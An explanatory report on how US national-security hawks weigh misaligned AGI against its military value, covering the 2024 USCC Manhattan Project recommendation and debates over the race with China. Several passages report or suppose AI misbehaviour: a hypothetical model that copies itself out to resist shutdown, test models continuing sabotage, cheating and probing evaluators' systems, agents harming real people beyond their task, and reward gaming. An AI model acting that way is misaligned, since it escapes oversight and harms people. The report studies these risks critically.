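# Do national-security hawks treat misaligned AGI as a threat or as a weapon?

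## What the question means: hawks, AGI and loss of control

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Many people in Washington who work on defense and China describe it as a military asset that the United States must build before China does. Alignment researchers, who study how to get AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intended, warn that such a system might not obey the country that built it. How seriously the first group takes this warning is mostly an empirical question, and the evidence is in public documents and in what officials have told reporters and Congress.

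Nobody in Washington proposes to build a weapon that disobeys, so the open question is how officials who think of AGI as a weapon deal with the possibility that it won't obey. They might never raise the possibility, note it without acting on it, assign someone to study it, or limit what the military does because of it.

### Who the hawks are

In this report, a hawk is a policymaker or analyst who puts military strength and competition with China first. The word is not meant as a criticism, and it doesn't imply any particular view of AGI.

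The hawks' best-known statement on AGI came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI in November 2024. Congress created the commission in October 2000 to study what trade with China means for national security. Under its *Charter*, each party's leaders in each chamber appoint three of the twelve members, and the commission sends Congress a yearly report with recommendations, which are not binding.

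The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party is much younger. The House set it up in January 2023 by 365 votes to 65, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Vote Series I* (2023). All 65 opponents were Democrats, but 146 Democrats voted in favor, according to The Hill's *House easily passes resolution to create bipartisan China select committee*. The committee's task is to investigate China's economic, technological and security progress and to recommend policy.

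Besides these two bodies, there are officials in the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the White House, and the think tanks that advise them. One such think tank is RAND, a research organization with long ties to the military. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked a Senate Armed Services subcommittee what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the top one percent of human programmers. Another is the Special Competitive Studies Project, where Maykish, Bajraktari and colleagues (2024) note in *AGI Will Arrive in Three Ways* that many on their team have followed AGI since they worked for an earlier federal commission on AI.

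Some AI executives belong on the list too. The day after attending Donald Trump's second inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that America "Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of appeals like his, points out that Scale had won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022. Wang's commercial interest is a reason to check what his argument leaves out, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

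### How China became the common frame

American fear of losing an AI race dates from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Companies quickly saw that this fear could be useful to them. That year, Transformer recounts, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned people in US intelligence about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions in government money so that OpenAI could keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors pull ahead.

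The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence made the frame official in its final report, delivered in March 2021. Its fifteen members were a bipartisan group of technologists, executives, academics and security professionals. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote that "we must win the AI competition" with China and asked for $40 billion in federal research money, which they called a modest down payment. Klein reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the commissioners believed the United States could compete without ending joint research or cutting off all trade in technology.

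The dangers in that letter set a pattern. Schmidt and Work feared that AI tools would become "weapons of first resort", and their examples were states spreading disinformation, criminals launching cyberattacks and terrorists arming cheap drones. In every example, people do the harm and the AI does what they want.

AGI was a minor topic for NSCAI, whose final report argued over more than 750 pages for competing harder. In a January 2021 draft, NSCAI judged breakthroughs toward AGI "decades away and in no way guaranteed", but added that the country should not shy away from working toward systems with more human-like abilities. In the final report, published later that year, the commissioners acknowledged that AGI could be dangerous and called for research on aligning it with human values.

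The case appealed to both parties. Senior Democrats and Republicans already saw the US in a long struggle with China for supremacy, and The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* describes the report as reinforcing that view. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Not everyone behind those controls had made their career in defense. Jason Matheny, for example, had researched existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) at Oxford before working for the 2021 commission. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, by an opponent of the controls, traces how a concern in 2021 and 2022 that anyone might misuse advanced AI narrowed into a concern that China might misuse it or reach AGI first.

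OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after the controls, and three further ideas then spread among policymakers: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead in power so large that rivals could neither resist nor catch up. All three had circulated for years among people who worried about AI escaping control. The hawks had adopted part of the alignment researchers' picture of the future, so it is hard to believe that they had never come across the rest, including the fear that AI would escape control.

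People disagree about whether China is running the same race. Transformer notes that the country's main blueprint for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best human experts in nearly every domain) and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. But the heads of several Chinese companies say they are pursuing AGI, with far less money than their American rivals. Officials in Washington have kept invoking the race even as policy changed. Biden's officials used it to justify restrictions on chips, and Trump's used it to justify removing rules on American companies.

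### AGI, misalignment, loss of control, misuse

Definitions of AGI vary, and the military sense is decades old. METR's *AGI*, a survey of definitions by an organization that tests AI models, includes one from 1997 that arose in writing on international security. It covers systems usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. The law that guided the 2021 commission defined "artificial intelligence" rather than AGI, and a system qualifies if it can learn from experience and improve when exposed to data. That definition is broad enough to cover a spam filter as well as AGI. When an official promises to win in "AI", readers often have to look further to find out whether the official means AGI.

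Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers and operators did not intend. It can happen because engineers train a modern AI system, a neural network, on enormous amounts of data and adjust it until its behavior looks right, rather than writing that behavior line by line. They cannot simply read off what the network has learned to pursue. In an early and harmless case in February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, built as a search assistant, produced threats to blackmail and hack a professor. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* recounts the episode and the researcher Connor Leahy's question about what the same flaw would do in a system that could carry out such threats.

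Loss of control is a situation that misalignment, a property of a system, makes more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Either can occur without the other. A misaligned system on a sealed computer may never escape, and people can lose control without any system rebelling. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases where people passively hand over control, and it also warns that someone might deliberately release a highly independent system.

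Experts disagree widely about how likely any of this is, so a hawk who doubts the danger is not ignoring a settled result. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible, but still recommends that governments keep watching the abilities that would make them possible.

Misuse is harm that a person or state does with an AI system that works as its user wishes. Governments find it the easier subject because it has a human culprit and resembles problems they already police. According to the same 2026 assessment, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, concentrates on risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The mandate of South Korea's equivalent institute includes loss of control.

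### Three ways for a powerful model to go wrong

Suppose the United States has built an AGI that can break into almost any computer network.

In one case, Chinese agents copy the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves, and run it in Beijing against American power grids. The model works perfectly but is now under Chinese control. Better locks and staff vetting would have helped.

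In another, the model stays in American hands and a reckless commander orders it to blind a rival's missile-warning satellites during a crisis. The model obeys, and the rival takes this for the start of a nuclear attack. The locks are irrelevant here because the failure was in the chain of command. The 2021 commission's main safeguard for autonomous weapons, set out in NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, was that a human commander or operator must authorize their use. That rule is worth having, but it offers little protection when the person authorizing the attack is reckless.

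In the last case, the model's operators tell it to search for weaknesses in friendly networks. No one has stolen the model or given it a bad order. While working, it copies itself to outside machines because a shutdown would keep it from finishing. It keeps running after its operators try to stop it, and no one controls it.

Making AI more obedient would help greatly in that last case. But it would do nothing to prevent the theft, and it would make the stolen model more useful to the thief and the reckless order more likely to succeed. Guarding the weights against foreign spies does little about a model that misbehaves for its rightful owners. A policymaker can therefore spend heavily on "AI security" without addressing the danger that concerns alignment researchers.

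### Four positions on threat and weapon

Hawks can consistently see AGI as both a threat and a weapon. The claim that it would be a decisive weapon rests on what it could do, such as knocking a rival's nuclear arsenal offline, which TIME lists among officials' hopes and fears. A system that could do that to China could also do it to the United States. The more powerful someone believes AGI would be, the more it matters whether it obeys. Anyone who accepts that power but dismisses the danger must also assume that obedience will come with the power or be easy to achieve. Much of the disagreement is about that assumption, which hawks seldom state.

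A person can take four positions. Some treat AGI only as a weapon. They believe it would bring decisive advantage and that the United States must have it first, and they do not consider whether it would obey. The 2024 call for a Manhattan Project is the usual example.

Others treat AGI only as a threat. Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* for closing "the Gates" to AGI and superintelligence and building other kinds of AI instead. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, answered the 2024 recommendation by warning that a race would almost inevitably produce an "inherently uncontrollable" intelligence. People in this camp accept that AGI would be powerful but doubt that any country could wield it.

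A person can also hold both views. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser and a central figure in the chip controls, told TIME that "we have to take the possibility of dramatic misalignment extremely seriously". He saw no contradiction between safety and trying hard to win the race, because he thought winning was worthwhile only if the resulting AI worked for Americans and not against them.

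The remaining position is that AGI is neither a threat nor a weapon, because it is hype, far off, or too vague to plan around. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defense think tank, similarly argues that the term has no clear definition and should not steer policy. Some critics far from the hawks also hold this position. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* treats AGI as a story that serves AI companies, and faults both the Biden and Trump administrations for helping them race toward it.

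This last view is easy to mistake for the weapon-only one, because an official can want American dominance in AI and talk constantly about beating China without believing in AGI. David Sacks, as the Trump White House's AI czar, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology, which is a goal about market share. An official who doesn't believe in AGI sets aside loss of control for a different reason than one who expects AGI and trusts it to obey, and different evidence would change his mind.

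Institutions also change their positions. In August 2026, CNAS published a report on what AGI would mean for competition with China, which assumes that AGI is imminent or already here but takes no stand on whether it will arrive (CNAS, 2026). It is therefore safer to assign a position to a person or a document than to an organization.

### Silence, mention, task, limit

It is hard to infer positions from official papers because their drafters rarely explain what they believe. A more practical measure is a document's level of engagement with loss of control, which ranges from ignoring it to letting it constrain a decision. The sentences in the table are invented.

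| Level | What the drafters do | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Leave loss of control out | "The United States will field the world's most capable AI before any competitor." |
| Mention | Name the danger and ask nothing of anyone | "Advanced AI systems may act in ways their operators did not intend." |
| Assigned task | Give a named official or agency work to do on it | "Within 180 days the Secretary shall report on methods for stopping an AI system that resists shutdown." |
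| Binding limit | Forbid or halt something unless a condition is met | "No commander may connect a frontier model to a weapons network until testers confirm that operators can shut it down." |

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the best performance of its time. The last step in the table, from a task to a limit, is a big one because a limit can delay a program that a general wants, while a task can result in only a good study that no one consults.

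Warnings about terrorists, hackers or Chinese spies, however alarming, do not raise a document's level, because they concern misuse and theft. The word "control" alone does not raise it either, because officials also use the word for export controls and for a commander's authority over troops.

Some documents are hard to place on the scale. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 does not mention AGI or losing control of superhuman AI, as TIME observed. Yet the plan concedes that frontier systems are "poorly understood" and urges agencies to prioritize research on "interpretability, control, and robustness", which is much of what an alignment researcher would ask for. It could be classed as silent on misaligned AGI or, more generously, as treating it as a task under another name.

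The scale also covers only what governments publish. Starting in 2022, Sullivan ran planning exercises in the White House Situation Room on how a race to AGI might unfold. The Departments of Defense, State, Energy and Commerce took part, and the details remain classified. A topic's absence from a public document is weak evidence about what officials have discussed in private, though it is better evidence about what they have been willing to commit themselves to.

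## The argument for reaching AGI first as a decisive weapon

The case for racing to AGI as a weapon depends on five claims, which hawks rarely write out together. Put as strongly as possible, it goes like this:

1. AGI would give the country that has it a decisive military advantage.
2. The first country to reach AGI could keep that advantage.
3. China is racing to get there.
4. An AGI built in America would do what America orders.
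5. So the American government should hasten its arrival.

The argument doesn't require certainty. Someone who gives each of the first four claims an 80 percent chance, and treats them as independent, should put the chance that all four are true at about 41 percent. That is easily enough to justify a large defense program if China might otherwise acquire a decisive weapon.

But the consequences depend on which claim is false. If AGI isn't decisive, or the lead disappears, or China was never racing, the United States will have overspent on a technology that is still useful. If the AGI does not obey, the United States will have rushed to create the danger itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, probably the best-known version of the argument, discusses that possibility.

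Mitre gave the Senate subcommittee a broader list of five "hard national security problems" that AGI could bring. The list is based on a February 2025 paper he wrote with his RAND colleague Joel Predd. The last column of the table is an attempt to sort the problems into reasons to hurry and reasons not to, which Mitre did not do.

| Problem | What could happen | Is it a reason to get there first? |
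|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | One country suddenly gains a decisive capability, such as a cyberattack that leaves the victim unable to strike back in kind | Yes |
| Systemic shifts | AGI changes what wins wars, for instance whether forces can still hide | Partly, but adopting AGI widely matters more than inventing it |
| Empowered nonexperts | AGI acts as a "malicious mentor" that coaches amateurs through building dangerous weapons | No, since American models could do the coaching |
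| Artificial entities | An AGI acts on its own, perhaps against its makers' intentions, and resists being turned off | No, unless someone first learns to prevent it |
| Instability | Countries racing for AGI misread each other and attack early | No |

### Would AGI be decisive?

Drexel's *Promethean Rivalry* compares AI's likely effect on world power with that of nuclear weapons in the last century. The comparison conveys the stakes but doesn't explain how AGI would win a war. Hawks usually have in mind cyberattacks, faster weapons research or nuclear forces.

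In a cyberattack, Mitre's million tireless programmers could search an enemy's software for unknown flaws, break into thousands of networks and disable them all at once. Mitre calls this a "splendid first cyber strike" because the victim would have no working cyber forces to retaliate with. But the victim might still have missiles, so a cyberattack alone is decisive only against a country that cannot retaliate by other means.

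Proponents hope AGI would compress decades of weapons research into a few years. But even a brilliant design for drone swarms would need factories, suppliers, trained crews and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree with one another. In the RAND study *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) puts the time to build a chip factory at 2.5 to 6.5 years. AGI might shorten that. Still, Mitre told the senators that in military history, the ability to adopt a technology has mattered more than discovering it first.

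The nuclear version matters most because nuclear weapons currently prevent one great power from conquering another. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) examines it in essays commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's international affairs center. In one essay, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will probably not end the nuclear stalemate. A nuclear-armed country can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. To overcome this protection, the owner of an AGI would need either a first strike that destroyed everything the enemy could fire back or a nearly perfect defense.

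A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, truck-mounted missiles, airborne bombers and hidden stockpiles at almost the same moment, and nobody could rehearse it. If, hypothetically, the attack had a thousand independent steps and each worked 99.9 percent of the time, there would be about a 37 percent chance that all of them worked. At 99.99 percent per step, there would still be almost a one in ten chance that something went wrong, and the attacker could lose several cities. An attacker could instead use cyberattacks to cut the enemy's leaders off from their weapons, but Fearon expects that to work only temporarily, so bombs or a change of government would have to follow.

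The other side would also respond. It could add decoys, keep its command systems off outside networks, or authenticate orders with codes printed on paper. It could hide weapons on the seabed or smuggle them into the attacker's own country, where no missile shield would stop them. Fearon thinks worry about American missile defenses has already helped push Russia to develop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. He admits he has no answer to an AGI that could brainwash a country's leaders. But he points out that if AGI's powers had no limits, racing for them would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with them.

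Fearon is persuasive on his main question, whether AGI would let one country seize large amounts of territory from a nuclear power, but hawks also worry about smaller wars. He accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, and that an AGI able to cripple the enemy's networks while securing its own side's could be a great help in a conventional war, at least for a while. A country could lose a war while it was still building countermeasures. Leaders might also act on false beliefs about AGI. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, argues that fear of a disarming strike could lead a government to attack first, even if no such strike were possible.

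AGI could also bring power more slowly, by strengthening the whole economy and the military along with it. An OpenAI paper on international security observes that broad technological advances and economic strength have often shifted the balance of power more than particular weapons. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* sets out a framework for how Washington or Beijing could gain or lose power as AGI arrives. It starts from the premise that AGI does not turn into power automatically, so a country could be first and still lose influence if it used AGI badly. This slower route is more believable than a wonder weapon, but it makes the date of the breakthrough less important. It also doesn't answer Fearon's objection, because a bigger economy does not make it safe to invade a nuclear power.

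The first claim is therefore believable only in a form too weak to support the argument. AGI could bring a large military advantage, perhaps large enough to decide a war over Taiwan, but it is much less likely to bring a lead that no nuclear-armed rival could resist.

### Could the first country stay ahead?

Technological leads usually fade because rivals copy the leader. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* argues that lasting dominance would require a breakthrough that the leader can defend against imitators. The usual candidate is an AI system that improves itself faster and better than people could, turning a lead of a few months into one of many years. The article describes this as unlikely and reports growing skepticism even among many bullish researchers.

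Sytsma shows that a lead could also last without self-improving AI. The study models two rival economies and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware and capital they have. Left alone, such gaps tend to shrink, because the follower copies the technology and the leader runs out of new places to use it. But two things can push the other way. Wide use produces data that improves the AI, and better AI encourages wider use. When hardware is plentiful, the leader pulls away if

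$$\beta\rho > \lambda_x\lambda_z$$

On the left, $\beta$ measures how strongly wider use improves the technology, and $\rho$ measures how strongly better technology widens use. On the right, $\lambda_x$ and $\lambda_z$ are the rates at which the gaps in quality and in use change on their own. Both rates are negative when the gaps shrink, so their product is positive.

Suppose the quality gap shrinks by 15 percent a year and the gap in use by 20 percent. The right side is then 0.03. If $\beta$ and $\rho$ are both 0.1, the left side is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If they are both 0.2, it is 0.04 and the leader pulls away. If AI improves itself enough to make $\lambda_x$ positive, the right side turns negative and the leader pulls away even without the two feedbacks.

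So a modest change in $\beta$ and $\rho$ determines whether being first matters for a year or for good, and nobody knows their values. Sytsma had no data for either and drew both at random between 0 and 1. With the ranges chosen for the other two parameters, the right side is never more than about 0.11, and roughly two-thirds of the random draws exceed even that. Lasting dominance was common but not inevitable in the simulations, partly because of the ranges chosen.

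Sytsma also concludes that economic dominance would not by itself let a country coerce others, and that a country that has fallen behind does better by responding early than by responding forcefully later. Hawks can cite the second conclusion as a reason for urgency, but Beijing has the same reason to respond early to an American lead.

Theft could also end a lead. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, warns in Kreps and colleagues that the leading companies are far from ready to stop a capable government from stealing their models. He expects other countries to be close behind by default, limited mainly by the computing power they have to run what they copy or steal. If he's right, keeping the advantage depends more on chips and security than on reaching AGI a few months earlier.

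### Is China racing for AGI?

The answer depends partly on whether "China" means the government or the companies. The government's main AI plan, as the previous section noted, concentrates on industry and doesn't mention AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise finds Chinese developers competing along other lines, because of constraints on the industry and Beijing's priorities. *Sharper* (2026), from CNAS, a think tank that is not soft on China, describes the American and Chinese strategies as dramatically different.

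Mitre told the Senate that leading laboratories in both countries were in "hot pursuit" of AGI, and several Chinese executives have said so themselves. An executive's ambition isn't a state weapons program, and companies everywhere have reasons to talk up their goals. But the Chinese government could take over or direct a successful company's work, so hawks have reason not to be reassured by an official plan that omits AGI.

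The models themselves are better evidence of what China could do. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, compared leading models on cyber skills, which matter greatly to the military argument. Two open Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Anyone can download an open model, while the developers of closed models keep the weights private. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months between the two kinds. The comparison is an imperfect measure of the gap between the countries, because it covers only cyber skills and excludes closed Chinese models. It also doesn't account for how many copies of a model each country has the chips to run.

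A gap that small supports one part of the hawks' argument, since China could reach AGI soon after the United States, or first if an American project ran into trouble. But it weakens another part, since an American lead might last only a few months unless self-improvement or one of Sytsma's feedbacks extended it.

Beijing's intentions may change as well. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on planning for several possible AI futures, argues that whether China races or holds back will depend partly on how fast its leaders think AI is progressing and how hard they think it would be to catch up. American decisions, such as tightening or loosening export controls, affect how hard catching up is. Even a partial Chinese effort could leave China just behind the United States or, unexpectedly, level with it.

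The public evidence therefore supports the claim that Chinese companies want AGI and are months behind, but there is much less sign that the Chinese state is pursuing it as a decisive weapon. Hawks can still rely on this claim, though it is narrower than the usual one, because a rival that could build AGI is a danger even if it is not racing. But it justifies watching China closely and being ready to respond more than it justifies a crash program.

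### Would an American AGI obey?

Analysts who debate AGI's military value mostly leave out misalignment. Sytsma states that the study assumes countries can deploy AGI reliably and does not model alignment failures, misuse or loss of control. Fearon says which of Mitre and Predd's five problems deserve more attention, but says he has no considered view on artificial entities. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, discusses AI systems that make things up, but that is a failure of accuracy, and an AGI with the wrong aims could still be accurate.

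These are sensible ways to keep a study manageable. But a policymaker who combined the studies could follow the whole argument without finding any defense of the claim that an American AGI would obey. The claim is easy to overlook because nobody had reason to state it about earlier weapons, such as missiles, which can malfunction but cannot choose to do something else.

Mitre's entry on artificial entities did raise the problem, describing an AGI that might "break out of the box" and act beyond human control. He suggested using all five problems on his list to judge how the next National Defense Strategy dealt with AGI. By March 2025, senators responsible for military cyber policy had heard about misaligned AGI from a defense think tank, which listed it alongside wonder weapons.

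Brundage explains why a capable model won't necessarily be obedient. Developers now train models partly by trial and error, rewarding them when they appear to succeed. A model can learn from this to look successful, and some coding systems already produce what they predict people will accept as a solution instead of solving the problem. An AGI trained the same way might be extremely good at satisfying its testers without being loyal to them.

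Test results from 2026 give hawks some encouragement. The AI Security Institute tested several of Anthropic's models from earlier in the year and found none that sabotaged research unprompted. When the institute gave the models work in which sabotage was already under way, Mythos Preview actively continued it 7 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for Sonnet 4.6, 3 percent for Opus 4.6 and zero for Opus 4.7. The situation was artificial, so these percentages do not estimate how often a model would betray its operators in normal use. Models are also getting better at recognizing tests, which makes good behavior in a test less reassuring.

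Models have behaved worse when a task gave them a reason to break the rules. In one of the AI Security Institute's cyber tests, a setup mistake made the task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. It did no damage but set off a security alert.

The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a more serious case that followed. Testers had given AI agents internet access for a cyber evaluation so that the agents would have the tools a real attacker has. In a small number of runs, the agents used that access to take sustained action against real people, beyond what the task called for. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet controls and began monitoring runs as they happened. It resumed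 most of its testing around the start of October. This case should worry hawks more than the sabotage percentages, because the agents exceeded their instructions while working for a government and practicing cyber offense, the use that is supposed to make AGI a weapon.

In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for the institute in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that developers still cannot guarantee that AI agents will behave as intended. One fallback is to have a second system watch each agent and block harmful actions. But many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some of them faster than the researchers expected. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee raised a similar concern in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), concluding in November that the most capable models are advancing faster than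 people's ability to manage the risks.

The argument for a decisive weapon depends on AGI following instructions more reliably than today's models, which do so most of the time. Nobody has shown that it will. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. A hawk could answer that armies have always used imperfect equipment, and that the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 shows engineers fixing the problem. That would be a good answer for today's models, but AGI would be more capable and have far more power. This doesn't prove that an American AGI would disobey, and later models might follow instructions more reliably than current ones.

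### Does it follow that the government should hurry?

Some military writers think reaching AGI first would provide a decisive weapon. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, predicts AGI within a decade or sooner and calls for a new philosophy of war to help the "Free World" win the race to it.

Even if the other four claims were true, this conclusion would need more support. A government push would have to bring AGI to the United States sooner without helping China just as much through theft or imitation. It would also have to be a better use of money than the alternatives. If adoption matters more than invention, the Pentagon might gain more by learning to use the models it already has. If the danger is a disarming strike, hardening nuclear forces and command networks would help regardless of who built AGI first.

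Kreps also argues for speed, but her case does not depend on AGI being a decisive weapon. She thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when governments cannot tell how far their rivals have got and may assume the worst. Getting through that period quickly would leave less time for miscalculation, and a well-designed AGI could then help leaders foresee how a crisis might escalate. Her case is of limited use to hawks because it requires enough openness for rivals to follow each other's progress, and she wants countries to treat AGI as shared infrastructure, not as a secret weapon. A classified military project would deepen the uncertainty she worries about.

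Kreps's case also depends on timing. In 2025 she expected full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, which would be a long and dangerous wait. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is closer to right, the murky period before AGI is already too short for shortening it to matter much.

Brundage's main objection is that haste makes AI less safe. He points out that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allowed the company to relax its safeguards if competitors relaxed theirs, and that outside testers who once had months with a new model now often have days or weeks. Better testing methods may explain some of the shorter testing time, but he attributes part of it to competition. The claims in the hawks' argument therefore affect each other, because the harder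 the government pushes for an early AGI, the less time anyone has to make sure it obeys. For this reason, some critics say that racing defeats its own purpose.

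## The 2024 commission's call for a Manhattan Project for AGI

The idea that the American government should hasten AGI became official advice on November 19, 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) sent Congress its annual report. The first of its 32 recommendations was a program for AGI like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War.

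Congress can ignore the commission's advice, but sometimes turns it into law. In 2017 the commissioners proposed changes to how the government screens foreign investment, and Congress adopted many of them the next year, according to USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission’s 2025 Recommendations* (2025). The advice also carries weight because the commission is bipartisan. In USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), the chairman and vice chair wrote that all 12 commissioners had voted for the report, after six public hearings with 59 expert witnesses and classified briefings. Some members might not have defended every proposal in a document of almost 800 pages, but the commissioners also agreed on the ten most important recommendations and listed the AGI program first.

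### What the commissioners asked for

The commissioners wanted Congress to pay for a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. They asked for two specific measures but didn't propose a budget, a deadline or an agency to run the program.

One of the commission's recommendations was to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. Congress normally provides money a year at a time, which makes it risky for a company to build a data center for a government customer. A longer contract reduces that risk.

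The other was a "DX rating" for "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". Under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, the government can make companies fill military orders before commercial ones. Most of these orders have the lower of two ratings, DO, and DX orders go ahead of them, so the commissioners were asking the Pentagon to rank AGI above most of its own weapons programs. Suppose a factory can make 600 AI servers a month, and it has DX orders for 500 from the AGI program, DO orders for 300 from a radar network, and ordinary orders for 600 from a cloud company. The AGI program gets all 500, the radar network gets 100, and the cloud company gets none. In 2007, Defense Secretary Robert Gates gave the DX rating to armored trucks that protected troops in Iraq from roadside bombs.

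The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", which "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The journalist Garrison Lovely noticed on the day of release that the two halves of this definition don't match. A system that equals people in every domain meets the first half, but to meet the second it must also beat the best mathematician at mathematics and the best general at strategy, which is closer to superintelligence.

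Under this definition, Congress couldn't tell when the program had succeeded or when to stop paying for it. OpenAI's 2018 charter, one of the sources in METR's survey of definitions, sets a lower bar that is easier to check: highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The commissioners recommended racing to build either a system about as capable as people or one that outthinks the best of them at everything, apparently without noticing the inconsistency. The difference also matters for safety, because people can often check the work of the first kind of system but would find it much harder to check the second.

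The Washington Times (2024) and the trade publication MeriTalk both quoted the definition with "usurp" in place of "surpass", so more than one version may have circulated. "Usurp" means to seize power without the right to it, which is roughly what alignment researchers fear AGI might do.

### What the commissioners left out

The recommendation contains no safety provisions. It does not require anyone to test the AGI before using it, give any official the power to halt the program, or fund research on making the system obey.

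The commissioners could have asked for a report within 180 days on how to keep an AGI under control. Another of their ten main recommendations included a safeguard, letting a federal agency order recalls of dangerous Chinese consumer goods, and a third would give the Director of National Intelligence 180 days to assess how well American spies could detect Chinese preparations for war. A defender could say that a recommendation is only a paragraph or two, and that Congress and the executive branch would add the details later. But the commissioners included the details they cared about in the AGI recommendation, including the exact priority rating.

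The government already had expertise on AI risk. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which grew out of the Manhattan Project, set up a center for AI security research in 2023. Its founding director, Edmon Begoli, was studying existential risks from AI. He told The Washington Times in April 2024 that he worried less about a machine that hated people than about one extremely good at its job, which he said "can hurt us because it's misaligned".

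### What evidence did they have?

The commissioners found that the United States led in AI models and total computing power and, together with like-minded countries, had the advantage in advanced chips. China was advancing rapidly and applying AI to military uses such as drones and decision-making, but it was having "mixed success" across the competition as a whole. These findings concern AI in general and don't amount to an emergency. They could justify tighter export controls or a bigger research budget, but they don't show that China had a program to build AGI.

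The supporting chapter, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), covers AI alongside quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries. It draws heavily on a February 2024 hearing, whose witnesses included people from RAND, a biotechnology commission and a defense software company (USCC, 2024). A witness from CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, reviewed Chinese investment in AI, the institutions behind its commercial development, and how Beijing governs it.

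Jacob Helberg, who co-chaired that hearing, went much further when the report came out, telling Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" and that the countries first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. Helberg was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the military.

Lovely found no support for Helberg's claim in the report. He counted only a handful of references to AGI in its 793 pages, all in passages recommending that the United States build it. He asked Helberg for comment and got no reply. He also found mistakes that made him doubt whether anyone who knew the technology had read a draft. The commissioners referred several times to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and called OpenAI "a closed model" when it is a company. They also made the meaningless claim that generative AI can "transmit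 algorithms into text".

The mistakes are embarrassing, but they don't affect the main argument much. A person can confuse a chatbot with the model behind it and still be right that AGI would change the balance of power. Lovely's own evidence about Chinese intentions was also limited. He relied partly on the Chinese government's 2017 plan for AI, which predates ChatGPT and is a poor guide to what Chinese leaders wanted in late 2024. He conceded that he had not shown that China wasn't racing to build AGI. He was more persuasive in arguing that the burden of proof fell on the commission. Its job is to collect evidence on China, and its top recommendation depended on China's intentions, so it should have been able to produce some evidence of them.

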